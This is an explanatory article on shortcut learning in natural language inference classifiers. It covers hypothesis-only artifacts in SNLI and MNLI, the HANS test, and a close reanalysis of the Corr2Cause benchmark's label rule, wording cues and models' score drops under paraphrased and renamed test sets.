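# Shortcut learning in fine-tuned natural language inference classifiers: what paraphrased and renamed test sets show

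## What is an inference classifier, and what does it mean for one to take a shortcut?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. An inference classifier is a model that takes in both texts and returns a label for the pair. Researchers usually make one by fine-tuning, which means further training a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, using labelled examples of this task. Such a classifier can score above 90 out of 100 on held-out examples and still lose a third or more of that score when somebody rewords the test or renames its variables, even though the right answers stay the same. A likely reason is that the classifier has learned a shortcut, a decision rule that works on the usual test data but fails when a cue unrelated to the task changes.

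A photo caption makes the task concrete. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, took the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and gave three hypotheses for it:

- "There are animals outdoors." This must be true if the premise is, so the premise entails it.
- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." This might be true, and its label is neutral.
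- "The pets are sitting on a couch." The dogs cannot be running and sitting at once, so this is a contradiction.

About 2,500 crowd workers then did the same for other captions, writing one hypothesis per label without seeing the photo. This produced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 pairs split almost evenly among the three labels. The labels are fairly reliable. When four more people judged each of about 57,000 pairs, at least three of the five judgments agreed in 98% of cases. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) extended the approach to ten genres of written and spoken English, with a corpus of 433,000 pairs called MultiNLI or MNLI. It has a "matched" test set from the same kinds of text as the training data and a "mismatched" one from other kinds (*The RepEval 2017 Shared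 Task*, 2017).

RoBERTa, a model built at Facebook by Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), is a typical starting point for an inference classifier. Pretraining hides some of the words in 160 gigabytes of English text and adjusts the model's 355 million parameters until it predicts the hidden words well from their surroundings. This stage uses no inference labels. For fine-tuning, the premise and hypothesis go in as one sequence with a marker between them, and a small output layer turns the model's internal representation of the pair into a score for each label. Training then adjusts the parameters so that the correct label scores highest. Liu and colleagues ran up to ten passes over the labelled data and reached 90.2% accuracy on MNLI's development set. This procedure doesn't specify how the model should arrive at the label, so the model can use any feature of the pair that helps to predict it.

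### Cue, use and failure

The standard definition of a shortcut comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, who illustrate it with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures made the same way, but when the shapes moved to other corners, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to classify them by position instead of appearance.

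Geirhos and colleagues place such rules within a series of nested sets. Of all possible decision rules, some fit the training examples. Some of those also fit new examples from the same source, and a smaller group still works when the source changes. An overfitted rule fails on new examples from the same source, so an ordinary test reveals the problem. A shortcut passes that test and fails only when the source changes. People choose which rule counts as the intended one, but in NLI there is little dispute that the classifier should compare the meaning of the hypothesis with that of the premise.

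People use "shortcut" loosely to mean a cue in the data, a model's use of that cue, or the failure that follows when the cue is removed. It is useful to distinguish these. In *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022) did so by first searching SNLI for cues and then testing whether models exploit them. One pattern they found was a hypothesis that swaps the subject of the premise for an opposite or rival, such as "man" for "woman" or "dog" for "cat". It occurred in 1,235 of their training examples, and 91.1% of those were contradictions. This correlation is a property of SNLI, whether or not any model uses it. The swap also doesn't guarantee a contradiction, since "A man and a woman are talking" entails "A woman is talking".

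A particular classifier may or may not rely on the swap, even if the pattern is there to learn. Failure on altered data is evidence that it does, but weaker evidence than it may seem, because a model can also fail when the new items are just harder or stranger.

### What the older experiments found

The easiest way to find cues in an NLI dataset is to give a classifier only the hypotheses. The task makes no sense without the premise, so the classifier should do no better than always giving the most common label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, tried this with fastText, a simple program that looks only at which words and word pairs a text contains. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, against 34.3% for the most common label. On MNLI it got 53.9% on the matched set and 52.3% on the mismatched one, against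 about 35% for the most common label.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same experiment on ten datasets with a neural sentence encoder. On SNLI, the hypothesis-only model scored 69.00%, compared with 34.28% for the baseline. It beat the baseline on six of the ten datasets and exactly matched it on the other four, so the weakness is common but not inherent to the task. The largest relative gains came on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses people wrote on request.

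The cues come from the habits of those writers. Poliak and colleagues counted 52 SNLI hypotheses containing "nobody", all of them contradictions, and 108 containing "sleeping", 88% of them contradictions. A writer can contradict a caption about any activity by saying that the person is sleeping. Neutral hypotheses were longer than entailed ones, often because the writer had added a purpose. Gururangan and colleagues traced some of this to the instructions. The worked example about the dogs uses "animals" and "outdoors" for entailment and adds "to catch a stick" for the neutral case, and all three devices appear as cues throughout the corpus.

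Some hypothesis-only success is less worrying because it comes from knowledge about the world. In one of the ten datasets, the model correctly accepted that experts are sentient and rejected the claim that a campaign is, though it did so without using the premise.

To test whether full classifiers rely on these cues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test items into "easy" ones, which fastText had classified correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three leading models at the time scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. This gap is consistent with the model relying on the cues, but 72.7% is far above the one-third expected from guessing, so the model was clearly using the premise as well. Some of the hard items may also be hard for other reasons.

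Cues of this kind also appear in data written by language models. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses alone scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on NLI data written by GPT-4. But it matters how the data is collected. Hypothesis-only classifiers did poorly in *Adversarial NLI* (2019), where the writers were trying to fool a model.

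McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested more directly whether classifiers use shortcuts. They guessed in advance at three rules a classifier might have learned from MNLI, each of which gives the answer "entailed" when the hypothesis reuses the premise's words in a certain way. They then built a test set, HANS, with 30,000 items from thirty sentence templates, where the rules give the wrong answer for half the items. For each rule, the table shows an item it gets wrong, with the accuracy of BERT, RoBERTa's predecessor, after fine-tuning on MNLI.

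| Rule: answer "entailed" if the hypothesis is... | Premise | Hypothesis (does not follow) | BERT, rule right | BERT, rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| made of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

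Chance is 50% in every cell of the last two columns, and BERT's accuracy on MNLI itself was 84%. Three other models did about as badly as BERT on these items. Difficulty does not explain the pattern, since crowd workers got 76% of a sample right, with nearly equal accuracy on the two labels, and three linguists averaged 97%. BERT also seems to have had the grammatical knowledge it needed. It scored 0% on items that only swap subject and object, but other work had found the same pretrained model good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires some ability to tell which noun is the subject. McCoy and colleagues concluded that training on MNLI had done too little to make the model use this knowledge.

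They checked this by adding 30,000 new examples from the HANS templates to MNLI and retraining BERT, which then got almost every HANS example right. When they held some templates out of training, the improvement was uneven. A BERT that had seen passive premises only in non-entailed examples scored 0% on passives where the hypothesis did follow, perhaps because it had learned a new shortcut in place of the old one.

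All the classifiers in these experiments date from roughly 2016 to 2019 and are far smaller than current language models. Even the 2024 study of GPT-4's data used BERT as its classifier. The figures are good evidence that a classifier can get a respectable test score while relying on a bad rule, but they don't show how a current model would do on HANS.

### Why an ordinary test set misses a shortcut

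The usual way to test a classifier is to split one body of data at random, train on most of it and score the model on the rest. This can detect memorisation, but not reliance on a cue that runs through all the data, because the cue predicts the label about as well in the test portion as in training.

A classifier can follow a faulty rule and still lose little accuracy on MNLI. McCoy and colleagues found 2,419 training examples in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The hypothesis follows from the premise in 2,158 of them and does not in the other 261, so answering "entailed" every time would be right in about 89% of these cases. The 261 exceptions make up 0.07% of the 392,702 training examples. If the test set has the same mix, a classifier that gets every exception wrong loses less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

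The retrained BERT scored 84.4% on MNLI, against 84.1% for the original. On MNLI alone the two models would have looked the same, although the original failed nearly every HANS item on which word overlap misleads and the retrained one passed nearly all of them. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that people often discover such faults by chance or intuition.

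HANS depended on that kind of intuition, since its makers had to guess the rule before they could write items against it. Another approach requires less guesswork. If a change to an item cannot alter the right answer, it should not alter the model's answer either. Let *y*(*x*) be the right label for an item *x*, and *f*(*x*) the classifier's label. Let *T* be a change to the text, such as a synonym or a new name, that preserves the right label, so that *y*(*T*(*x*)) = *y*(*x*). If the classifier labels both versions correctly, then *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*). Whenever its two answers differ, at least one is wrong, even if we don't know which.

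McCoy and colleagues cite an early example in which Naik and colleagues appended "and true is true" to MNLI hypotheses. The phrase lowers the share of words that the hypothesis has in common with the premise, without changing the hypothesis's logical meaning. Making this kind of change to every item in an original test set produces a perturbed set with the same correct labels. The drop is a model's score on the original set minus its score on the perturbed set, in points.

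However, stability alone is little evidence that a classifier is good, since one that outputs "no" for every input always has a drop of zero.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

That useless classifier can also look accurate. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a fair summary on SNLI and MNLI because their labels are balanced. But many tests have only two labels, "follows" and "does not follow", with far more items in the second group. If 15 of 100 items have the positive label, "follows", a classifier that always answers "does not follow" is 85% accurate.

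Precision and recall look only at the positives. Precision is the share of the classifier's "yes" answers that are correct. Recall is the share of the true positives that it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a classifier cannot make up for terrible precision with perfect recall. Here are three classifiers on the same 100 items, with every score on a scale of 0 to 100:

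| Classifier | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 85 | 0 (by convention) | 0 | 0 |
| Always "yes" | 15 | 15 | 100 | 26.1 |
| Says "yes" 20 times, 12 of them correctly | 89 | 60 | 80 | 68.6 |

Between the first row and the last, accuracy rises by 4 points and F1 by almost 69. The middle row shows that, with this mix of labels, a classifier with no ability can reach an F1 of 26 by answering "yes" to everything, so a score that has fallen into the high twenties is only slightly better than that. The example resembles Corr2Cause, a test of inferring causation from correlation by Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, where answering "no" throughout gives an accuracy of 84.77% and an F1 of 0.

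## What does the Corr2Cause test ask, and which surface cues does its text contain?

Corr2Cause is an NLI task about statistics. The premise lists which variables in a small system correlate and which are independent. The hypothesis states a causal relation between two of them, and the classifier decides whether the hypothesis is valid, meaning that it follows from the premise. The variables are named with letters, so everyday knowledge doesn't help. Jin and colleagues chose this design because a model can answer many causal questions, such as whether touching a hot stove causes burns, by using facts from its training text.

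In the smallest items, the premise states that A and B form a closed system, with no hidden variables, and that A correlates with B. One hypothesis, "A directly causes B," is invalid because B could cause A instead. With three or more variables, correlations can sometimes show which variable causes which, and a model has to identify those cases.

### Causal graphs and the label rule

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Corr2Cause allows no loops, so no variable can be its own cause. If an arrow runs from A to B, A is a parent of B and B is its child. If the arrows lead from A to B through other variables, A is an ancestor of B and B is its descendant. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, and a collider is a common effect of them.

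The graph determines which variables correlate. Suppose A and B are linked only through C:

- In a chain (A → C → B) or a fork (A ← C → B), A and B correlate. The correlation disappears among cases that share the same value of C.
- In a collider (A → C ← B), A and B are independent. They become correlated among cases that share the same value of C.

The collider is the less intuitive of these. Suppose rain and a sprinkler are the only things that wet a lawn, and the sprinkler runs on a timer that ignores the weather. Knowing whether it rained then doesn't help you guess whether the sprinkler ran. But if the lawn is wet and it didn't rain, the sprinkler must have run.

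D-separation extends these rules to larger graphs. A set of variables d-separates two others if holding the set fixed blocks every path between them. A path is blocked if it contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in the set, or if it contains a collider and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in the set. Jin and colleagues also assume "faithfulness", meaning that every independence in the statistics comes from d-separation rather than from two influences that happen to cancel out.

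In a three-variable example, the premise is that A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A is independent of B. A and B have no direct link, since they would correlate if they did. Both must link directly to C, which leaves a chain in either direction, a fork or a collider. In a chain or fork, A and B would correlate through C, and the premise rules that out. Only the collider, A → C ← B, remains, so the valid hypotheses include "A directly causes C", "B directly causes C" and the hypothesis that A and B have a collider.

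After a small change to the premise, none of the three conclusions follows. Suppose A and B do correlate, but become independent once C is held fixed. The fork and both chains fit this premise, but the collider no longer does. A causes C in one of the remaining graphs and C causes A in the other two, so the premise doesn't establish either direction.

Graphs that imply the same independences, like these three, form a Markov equivalence class. All members of a class have the same links if one ignores the arrowheads, and the same colliders between variables that have no link to each other. Observational statistics alone cannot tell them apart. The label rule follows from this. For a premise *s* and a hypothesis *h*,

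*v*(*s*, *h*) = 1 if *h* is true in every causal graph that fits *s*, and 0 otherwise.

It is easy to misread the 0. "Invalid" covers hypotheses that cannot be true as well as ones that might be. "A directly causes B" gets the same label when A and B are independent as when they merely correlate. Jin and colleagues also released a supplementary version with three labels, which separates the two cases as contradiction and neutral. Their main experiments use two. (A diagram in the published paper pairs the collider premise above with "A directly causes B" and marks it valid. That must be a slip, because the premise makes A and B independent.)

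The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, gives the right answer every time. It starts by linking every variable to every other, then deletes the link between any two variables that are independent, either outright or with others held fixed. Next, it points arrows into the colliders and fills in any other directions that these force. The links that still have no direction are the ones on which the graphs in the equivalence class disagree. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) states that a model must recover this whole class, not just one graph that fits. The procedure does not depend on which letters name the variables or how the hypothesis phrases "causes", so Corr2Cause is a good test for shortcuts.

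### How the authors built the data

Jin and colleagues used a program to generate all of the Corr2Cause test. They enumerated the causal graphs with two to six variables, counting graphs that differ only in their variable names as one. The resulting 6,325 graphs fall into 2,376 Markov equivalence classes. For each class, the program wrote a premise stating the correlations and independences, then used fixed templates to write six hypotheses for each pair of variables, one per relation: parent, child, ancestor, descendant, confounder and collider.

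A class with *N* variables therefore has 3*N*(*N* − 1) hypotheses, which is 18 for three variables and 90 for six. Adding these up over all the classes gives 207,972 items, the size of the published dataset. The number of graphs grows so quickly with *N* that about 96% of the items have six variables.

Overall, 18.57% of the items are valid, but the share depends on the size of the system:

| Variables | Equivalence classes | Items | Valid |
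|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 0% |
| 3 | 5 | 90 | 3.33% |
| 4 | 20 | 720 | 7.50% |
| 5 | 142 | 8,520 | 13.01% |
| 6 | 2,207 | 198,630 | 18.85% |

The 3.33% for three variables is 3 items out of 90. These are the three conclusions from the collider example, and no other three-variable premise supports any hypothesis. Each premise opens with the number of variables, which is a weak cue because the table shows that "valid" is more likely when the number is larger.

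The experiments used version 1.0 of the data, which had exactly twice as many items, 415,944. The doubling would occur if the program took each pair of variables in both orders, because "A is a parent of B" and "B is a child of A" both produce the sentence "A directly causes B" under the same premise. Jin and colleagues later removed the duplicates, which left 1,162 test items. The test set behind their results had 2,246, of which 342 (15.23%) were valid. That share is lower than in the full data because they deliberately gave small graphs more weight, putting all the two- and three-variable items in the test and development sets.

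If the authors drew test items one at a time, nearly every six-variable "directly causes" item in the old test set had an exact copy in the training data. Even without duplicates, the six-variable data has only 2,207 different premises, each with 90 hypotheses, so a fine-tuned model would have seen almost every six-variable test premise during training, with other hypotheses. A high score on that test set could therefore come partly from recognising premises. Off-the-shelf models were not trained on these items, so they could not benefit in this way.

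### Cues in the wording

The dataset has a vocabulary of 65 tokens (words or pieces of words). A premise averages 424 tokens and a hypothesis about 11, most of which are fixed by the hypothesis's template. If hypotheses from some templates are labelled "valid" more often than others, a classifier can gain some accuracy by recognising the template and ignoring the premise.

Some templates do. Jin and colleagues published precision, recall and accuracy for each relation for one of their fine-tuned models, and the number of valid items can be worked out from those figures. For colliders, the scores fit a model that found 118 of the 121 valid items in a set of 373. The counts for the six relations add up to 2,246 items, 342 of them valid, which matches the expected totals. The parent and child templates share a row below because they produce the same wording.

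| Wording of the hypothesis | Test items | Valid | Share valid | PMI with "valid" (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There exists at least one collider (i.e., common effect) of X and Y. | 373 | 121 | 32.4% | +1.09 |
| X directly causes Y. | 750 | 123 | 16.4% | +0.11 |
| There exists at least one confounder (i.e., common cause) of X and Y. | 373 | 37 | 9.9% | −0.62 |
| X causes something else which causes Y. | 375 | 33 | 8.8% | −0.79 |
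| X is a cause for Y, but not a direct one. | 375 | 28 | 7.5% | −1.03 |

The last column is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more common a label is when a given phrase is present. For a phrase *w* and a label *ℓ*,

PMI(*w*, *ℓ*) = log [ P(*ℓ* | *w*) / P(*ℓ*) ].

The measure is zero when the phrase doesn't change how common the label is. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and +1 means the label is twice as common as usual. Collider hypotheses are valid a little more than twice as often as the average item, and "not a direct one" hypotheses about half as often.

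The cues in Corr2Cause come from causal inference itself, whereas those in SNLI came from the habits of crowd workers. A collider between two unlinked variables leaves a distinctive pattern of independences, so all the graphs in an equivalence class share it. Chains and forks leave identical patterns, so indirect causes and confounders are harder to establish. A classifier that learns that collider hypotheses are often valid has learned something true about causal inference. Using that fact in place of the premise is still a shortcut, because about two in three collider hypotheses are invalid.

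### The authors' table of suspicious phrases

Jin and colleagues looked for cues differently, by computing the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each label and every n-gram (run of words) of up to four tokens. They listed the ten n-grams whose PMI differed most between the two labels: "a cause", "a cause for", "A causes", "A causes something", "a direct", "a direct one", "for D", "for D but", "for E" and "for E but". All ten are associated with the invalid label, with PMI values between 1.58 and 1.69.

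These values cannot be ordinary PMI. A phrase has the highest possible PMI with the invalid label when it occurs only in invalid items, so that P(invalid | *w*) = 1. Since 81.43% of items are invalid, that maximum is log(1/0.8143), or 0.30 bits (0.21 with natural logarithms). The table lists values more than five times as high.

The ranking seems to be wrong as well as the scale, so it may not be usable either. Going by the templates, "a cause", "a cause for", "a direct" and "a direct one" all occur in every hypothesis of the form "X is a cause for Y, but not a direct one", and in no others. They should therefore have identical PMI, but the table gives four different values.

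The 1.692 for "a cause" equals log₂(0.6/0.1857), and its PMI with the valid label, −1.026, equals log₂(0.4/0.8143), so the calculation seems to have divided by the wrong label's share in each case. The 0.6 and 0.4 correspond to counts of 9 and 6. The counts would be 10 and 7 for the next phrase, "a cause for", and both would keep rising by one per row, apart from a single jump between "a direct one" and "for D". Because the rows are also in alphabetical order, these counts appear to be positions in an alphabetical word list rather than real word frequencies. This explanation is a reconstruction from the printed values. The paper's code release includes a script, data_stats.py, which may contain the actual calculation.

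The counts by relation confirm that, despite the error, "a cause for" and "a direct one" are associated with the invalid label. The association is much weaker than the table implies, with a correct PMI of about 0.13 bits on the test set. The table is also poor evidence about which cues are strongest, and it omits the word "collider", which has the strongest link to "valid" of any template.

### Cues in the names

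Jin and colleagues interpret "for D but" and "for E but" as variable-name cues, and "a cause for" and "a direct one" as cues in how the hypothesis is framed. This distinction motivated their two perturbed test sets, one with reworded hypotheses and one with renamed variables. But "for D but" occurs only inside "X is a cause for D, but not a direct one". Any hypothesis that contains it also contains "a cause for" and "a direct one", so the phrase may be linked to the invalid label for reasons unrelated to the letter D. Rewording the template removes the whole phrase, while renaming D changes only that letter, so neither change isolates a name cue from a wording cue.

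The way the authors built the graphs is better evidence for a name cue. To avoid loops, they put the variables in order and allowed arrows only from earlier ones to later ones. If the letters follow the same order, D can never cause A in the generated graph. A hypothesis is valid only if it holds in every graph that fits the premise, including the generated one, so "D directly causes A" would be invalid under every premise in the dataset. A classifier could then reject it from the alphabetical order of the letters alone.

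The paper doesn't explicitly state that the letters follow this order. The premise in its worked example fits the order, with A and B as the causes and C as the effect, but in an introductory illustration C causes B.

### How far a classifier can get without the premise

Jin and colleagues tested seventeen off-the-shelf models in 2023, and most did no better than giving the same answer every time. GPT-3 Curie, an early OpenAI model, had a recall of 100% and an accuracy equal to the share of valid items, so it must have answered "yes" to every item. GPT-3 Ada, a smaller model, answered "no" to every item. Results for some of the other models are shown below, alongside two rules that ignore the premise.

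| Model or rule | F1 | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 26.4 | 15.2 | 100 | 15.2 |
| "Yes" to every collider hypothesis, "no" to the rest | 33.8 | 32.4 | 35.4 | 78.9 |
| BART MNLI | 33.38 | 31.59 | 35.38 | 78.50 |
| GPT-4 | 29.08 | 20.92 | 47.66 | 64.60 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 27.82 | 16.57 | 86.55 | 31.61 |
| RoBERTa MNLI | 22.79 | 34.73 | 16.96 | 82.50 |
| GPT-3.5 | 21.69 | 17.79 | 27.78 | 69.46 |

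The paper compares the models with random guessing, which it reports as scoring an F1 of 20.38. That is a rather low baseline, since answering "yes" to everything scores 26.4. Only two models, GPT-4 and BART MNLI (a Facebook language model fine-tuned on MNLI), beat 26.4 by more than two points.

The collider rule beats all seventeen models. It labels 373 hypotheses valid, 121 of them correctly, which gives a precision of 121/373 and a recall of 121/342. BART MNLI has the same recall, so it also identified 121 valid hypotheses, and its precision implies that it labeled about 383 valid in total. BART would get these totals if it labeled all 373 collider hypotheses valid, plus ten others that were invalid. The match may be a coincidence, since different sets of answers can produce the same totals. Jin and colleagues released the models' outputs, so anyone could check this item by item.

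The 2023 scores are weak evidence of how current systems perform. Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, report that language models can match fine-tuned ones on Corr2Cause without any training on it. In their method, the model proposes candidate graphs and answers yes-or-no questions about what would change if someone intervened on a variable. A separate program uses the answers to update the probability of each graph. Their results are only loosely comparable with the 2023 scores, because Roy and Parbhoo average F1 over the relation types and describe a test set of 7,524 items. In the published data, that is the size of the five-variable training split, and no test set has that size.

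Adding the name cue improves the premise-blind rule. Suppose a classifier accepts every collider hypothesis, and also accepts "X directly causes Y" whenever X comes before Y in the alphabet. If the letters follow the order of the arrows, about 375 of the 750 "directly causes" items qualify, including all 123 valid ones. The combined rule, which involves no causal reasoning, would then accept about 748 items, 244 of them correctly, for a precision of about 33, a recall of 71 and an F1 of about 45. That F1 is more than 11 points above the score of the best off-the-shelf model of 2023.

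It is also only about half the 94.74 that the best fine-tuned model scored on the same items. That model must also rely heavily on the premise, either by deriving what the independences imply or by recognising premises it saw in training.

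## How far do fine-tuned models fall on Corr2Cause when the test is reworded or renamed?

Across seventeen models fine-tuned on Corr2Cause, the average F1 falls from 87.5 on the original test set to 61.0 when the hypotheses are reworded and to 46.4 when the variables are renamed. These averages and the drops below are calculated from the scores that Jin and colleagues published.

The paper's seventeen fine-tuned models are a different set from its seventeen off-the-shelf models. Four are GPT-3 models, which Jin and colleagues fine-tuned through OpenAI's service with its default settings. Five are open models that, like GPT-3, generate text one token at a time: three sizes of GPT-2 and two versions of Meta's LLaMA. The other eight are versions of BERT and RoBERTa, four of which had already been fine-tuned on MNLI.

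The authors chose settings such as the learning rate for the BERT and RoBERTa models based on scores on held-out validation data, and trained the models for about ten passes over the examples. The validation data has the same wording and letters as the training data, so this procedure did not favor models that could handle different wording or letters.

Jin and colleagues then ran the trained models, without further training, on two altered copies of the test set. The approach comes from research on adversarial attacks, where a program typically searches for a change of words that makes a classifier fail. They instead applied one fixed rule to every item, so the drops are not worst cases.

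### The two altered test sets

Here is one item, slightly shortened, in its three forms. It is the collider example again.

| Version | Premise | Hypothesis | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A correlates with C. B correlates with C. A is independent of B. | A directly causes C. | Valid |
| Paraphrased | A correlates with C. B correlates with C. A is independent of B. | A directly affects C. | Valid |
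| Renamed | Z correlates with X. Y correlates with X. Z is independent of Y. | Z directly causes X. | Valid |

The paraphrase test leaves the premise unchanged, and in this item it changes only one word. The renaming test, which the paper calls "variable refactorization", reverses the alphabet, so A becomes Z, B becomes Y, and so on through F, which becomes U. This changes the hypothesis and every statement in the premise, and the new letters never name variables in the training data.

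Renaming also reverses the alphabetical order of the variables. If a model had learned to reject "D directly causes A" from that order alone, the cue would now mislead it.

The paraphrases replace all six hypothesis templates:

| Relation of X to Y | Original template | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | X directly causes Y. | X directly affects Y. |
| Child | Y directly causes X. | Y directly affects X. |
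| Ancestor | X causes something else which causes Y. | X influences Y through some mediator(s). |
| Descendant | Y is a cause for X, but not a direct one. | Y influences X through some mediator(s). |
| Collider | There exists at least one collider (i.e., common effect) of X and Y. | X and Y together cause some other variable(s). |
| Confounder | There exists at least one confounder (i.e., common cause) of X and Y. | Some variable(s) cause(s) both X and Y. |

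A mediator is a variable in the middle of a causal chain. The original ancestor and descendant templates were worded differently, but their paraphrases are the same sentence with the letters swapped. The paraphrases also drop the word "collider", which had the strongest link to the label "valid".

Some of the paraphrases are looser than the originals. Jin and colleagues exclude parents from the ancestor relation, and the original wording makes this explicit with "but not a direct one". The paraphrase "X influences Y through some mediator(s)" also allows X to influence Y both directly and through a third variable. A careful reader could therefore answer "valid" to some paraphrased items labeled "invalid". One of the original templates, "X causes something else which causes Y", has the same problem. The ancestor and descendant relations make up 750 of the 2,246 test items. Only some of those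 would be ambiguous in this way, and the published results don't show how many of the models' errors are on them.

### The scores

The table gives each model's F1 on the three test sets, with the two drops.

| Fine-tuned model | Original F1 | Paraphrased F1 | Drop | Renamed F1 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 79.85 | 61.73 | 18.12 | 41.57 | 38.28 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 78.19 | 62.34 | 15.85 | 43.28 | 34.91 |
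| GPT-3 Curie | 81.23 | 64.93 | 16.30 | 45.32 | 35.91 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 85.52 | 65.01 | 20.51 | 46.96 | 38.56 |
| GPT2 | 89.18 | 56.76 | 32.42 | 31.70 | 57.48 |
| GPT2-Large | 94.29 | 55.95 | 38.34 | 31.99 | 62.30 |
| GPT2-XL | 94.30 | 60.32 | 33.98 | 43.95 | 50.35 |
| LLaMA-7B | 91.98 | 56.41 | 35.57 | 53.92 | 38.06 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.92 | 52.24 | 40.68 | 49.47 | 43.45 |
| BERT-Base | 69.29 | 61.13 | 8.16 | 35.20 | 34.09 |
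| BERT-Large | 85.26 | 63.64 | 21.62 | 38.54 | 46.72 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 87.60 | 65.58 | 22.02 | 53.12 | 34.48 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 89.10 | 65.05 | 24.05 | 60.20 | 28.90 |
| BERT-Base MNLI | 89.88 | 65.56 | 24.32 | 31.50 | 58.38 |
| BERT-Large MNLI | 90.19 | 67.24 | 22.95 | 52.04 | 38.15 |
| RoBERTa-Base MNLI | 94.27 | 57.42 | 36.85 | 62.83 | 31.44 |
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 94.74 | 55.45 | 39.29 | 67.87 | 26.87 |
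| **Mean** | **87.5** | **61.0** | **26.5** | **46.4** | **41.1** |

Every model does worse on both altered test sets. Renaming lowers scores more than paraphrasing does for fifteen of the seventeen models. The exceptions are the two RoBERTa models that had already been trained on MNLI.

A model's original score poorly predicts which change will lower its performance. GPT2-Large and RoBERTa-Large MNLI score within half a point of each other on the original test (94.29 and 94.74) and the paraphrased test (55.95 and 55.45), but 36 points apart on the renamed test.

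BERT-Base has the smallest drop in the table, 8.16 points under paraphrase, but this mostly reflects a low original score rather than robustness. It scored only 69.29 on the original test, where nearly half of its "valid" answers were wrong. Its paraphrased score of 61.13 is close to the average. All seventeen paraphrased scores lie between 52 and 67, so the models that fell furthest were generally those with the highest original scores.

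Scores on the renamed test are much more spread out, and some are very low. A rule that accepts every collider hypothesis and rejects all others still scores 33.8, because it doesn't depend on the letters that name the variables. GPT2, GPT2-Large and BERT-Base MNLI all score below that on the renamed test, although on the original test two of them scored around 89 or 90 and the third scored 94.

Earlier training on MNLI has no consistent effect across the tests. In all four pairs of models that differ only in this training, the MNLI version scores higher on the original test, and in three of them it also scores higher when the variables are renamed. When the hypotheses are paraphrased, the MNLI version scores about four points higher for both BERT models but eight to ten points lower for the RoBERTa models. Each model has only one score per test, so some of these differences may be luck.

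The text of the paper understates the largest paraphrase drop as 39.29 points, for RoBERTa-Large MNLI, and describes that model as the most sensitive to paraphrasing. The scores in the paper's table give a larger drop of 40.68 points for LLaMA2-7B. The 39.29 figure was correct in an earlier version of the paper, which covered only twelve models and left out the GPT-2 and LLaMA ones. When the authors added those five, they updated the largest renaming drop from 58.38 to 62.30 but apparently forgot the paraphrase figure. The first author's doctoral thesis, *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (Jin, 2024), reprints the results with the same mistake.

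### Which answers change after renaming

Jin and colleagues break down the result on the renamed test by causal relation for their best model, RoBERTa-Large MNLI. The counts in this table are calculated from those scores. "Found" counts the valid hypotheses that the model labelled valid, and "false alarms" counts the invalid hypotheses that it labelled valid.

| Relation | Valid items | Found: original → renamed | False alarms: original → renamed | F1: original → renamed |
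|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 65 | 63 → 46 | 3 → 12 | 96.18 → 74.80 |
| Child | 58 | 56 → 40 | 3 → 11 | 95.73 → 73.39 |
| Ancestor | 33 | 31 → 10 | 2 → 1 | 93.94 → 45.45 |
| Descendant | 28 | 28 → 5 | 2 → 1 | 96.55 → 29.41 |
| Collider | 121 | 118 → 81 | 17 → 27 | 92.19 → 70.70 |
| Confounder | 37 | 37 → 25 | 1 → 9 | 98.67 → 70.42 |
| **All** | **342** | **333 → 207** | **28 → 61** | **94.74 → 67.87** |

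The model makes 37 errors on the original test and 196 on the renamed one. Renaming mainly makes it reject valid inferences it used to accept, which account for 126 of the 159 additional errors. The other 33 are false positives.

The pattern is clearest for ancestors and descendants, the two relations that involve indirect causes. Renaming cut the number of hypotheses the model labelled valid from 33 to 11 for ancestors and from 30 to 6 for descendants. Most of the "valid" labels after renaming were correct, so precision stayed high, at 90.91% for ancestors and 83.33% for descendants, while recall fell to 30.30% and 17.86%.

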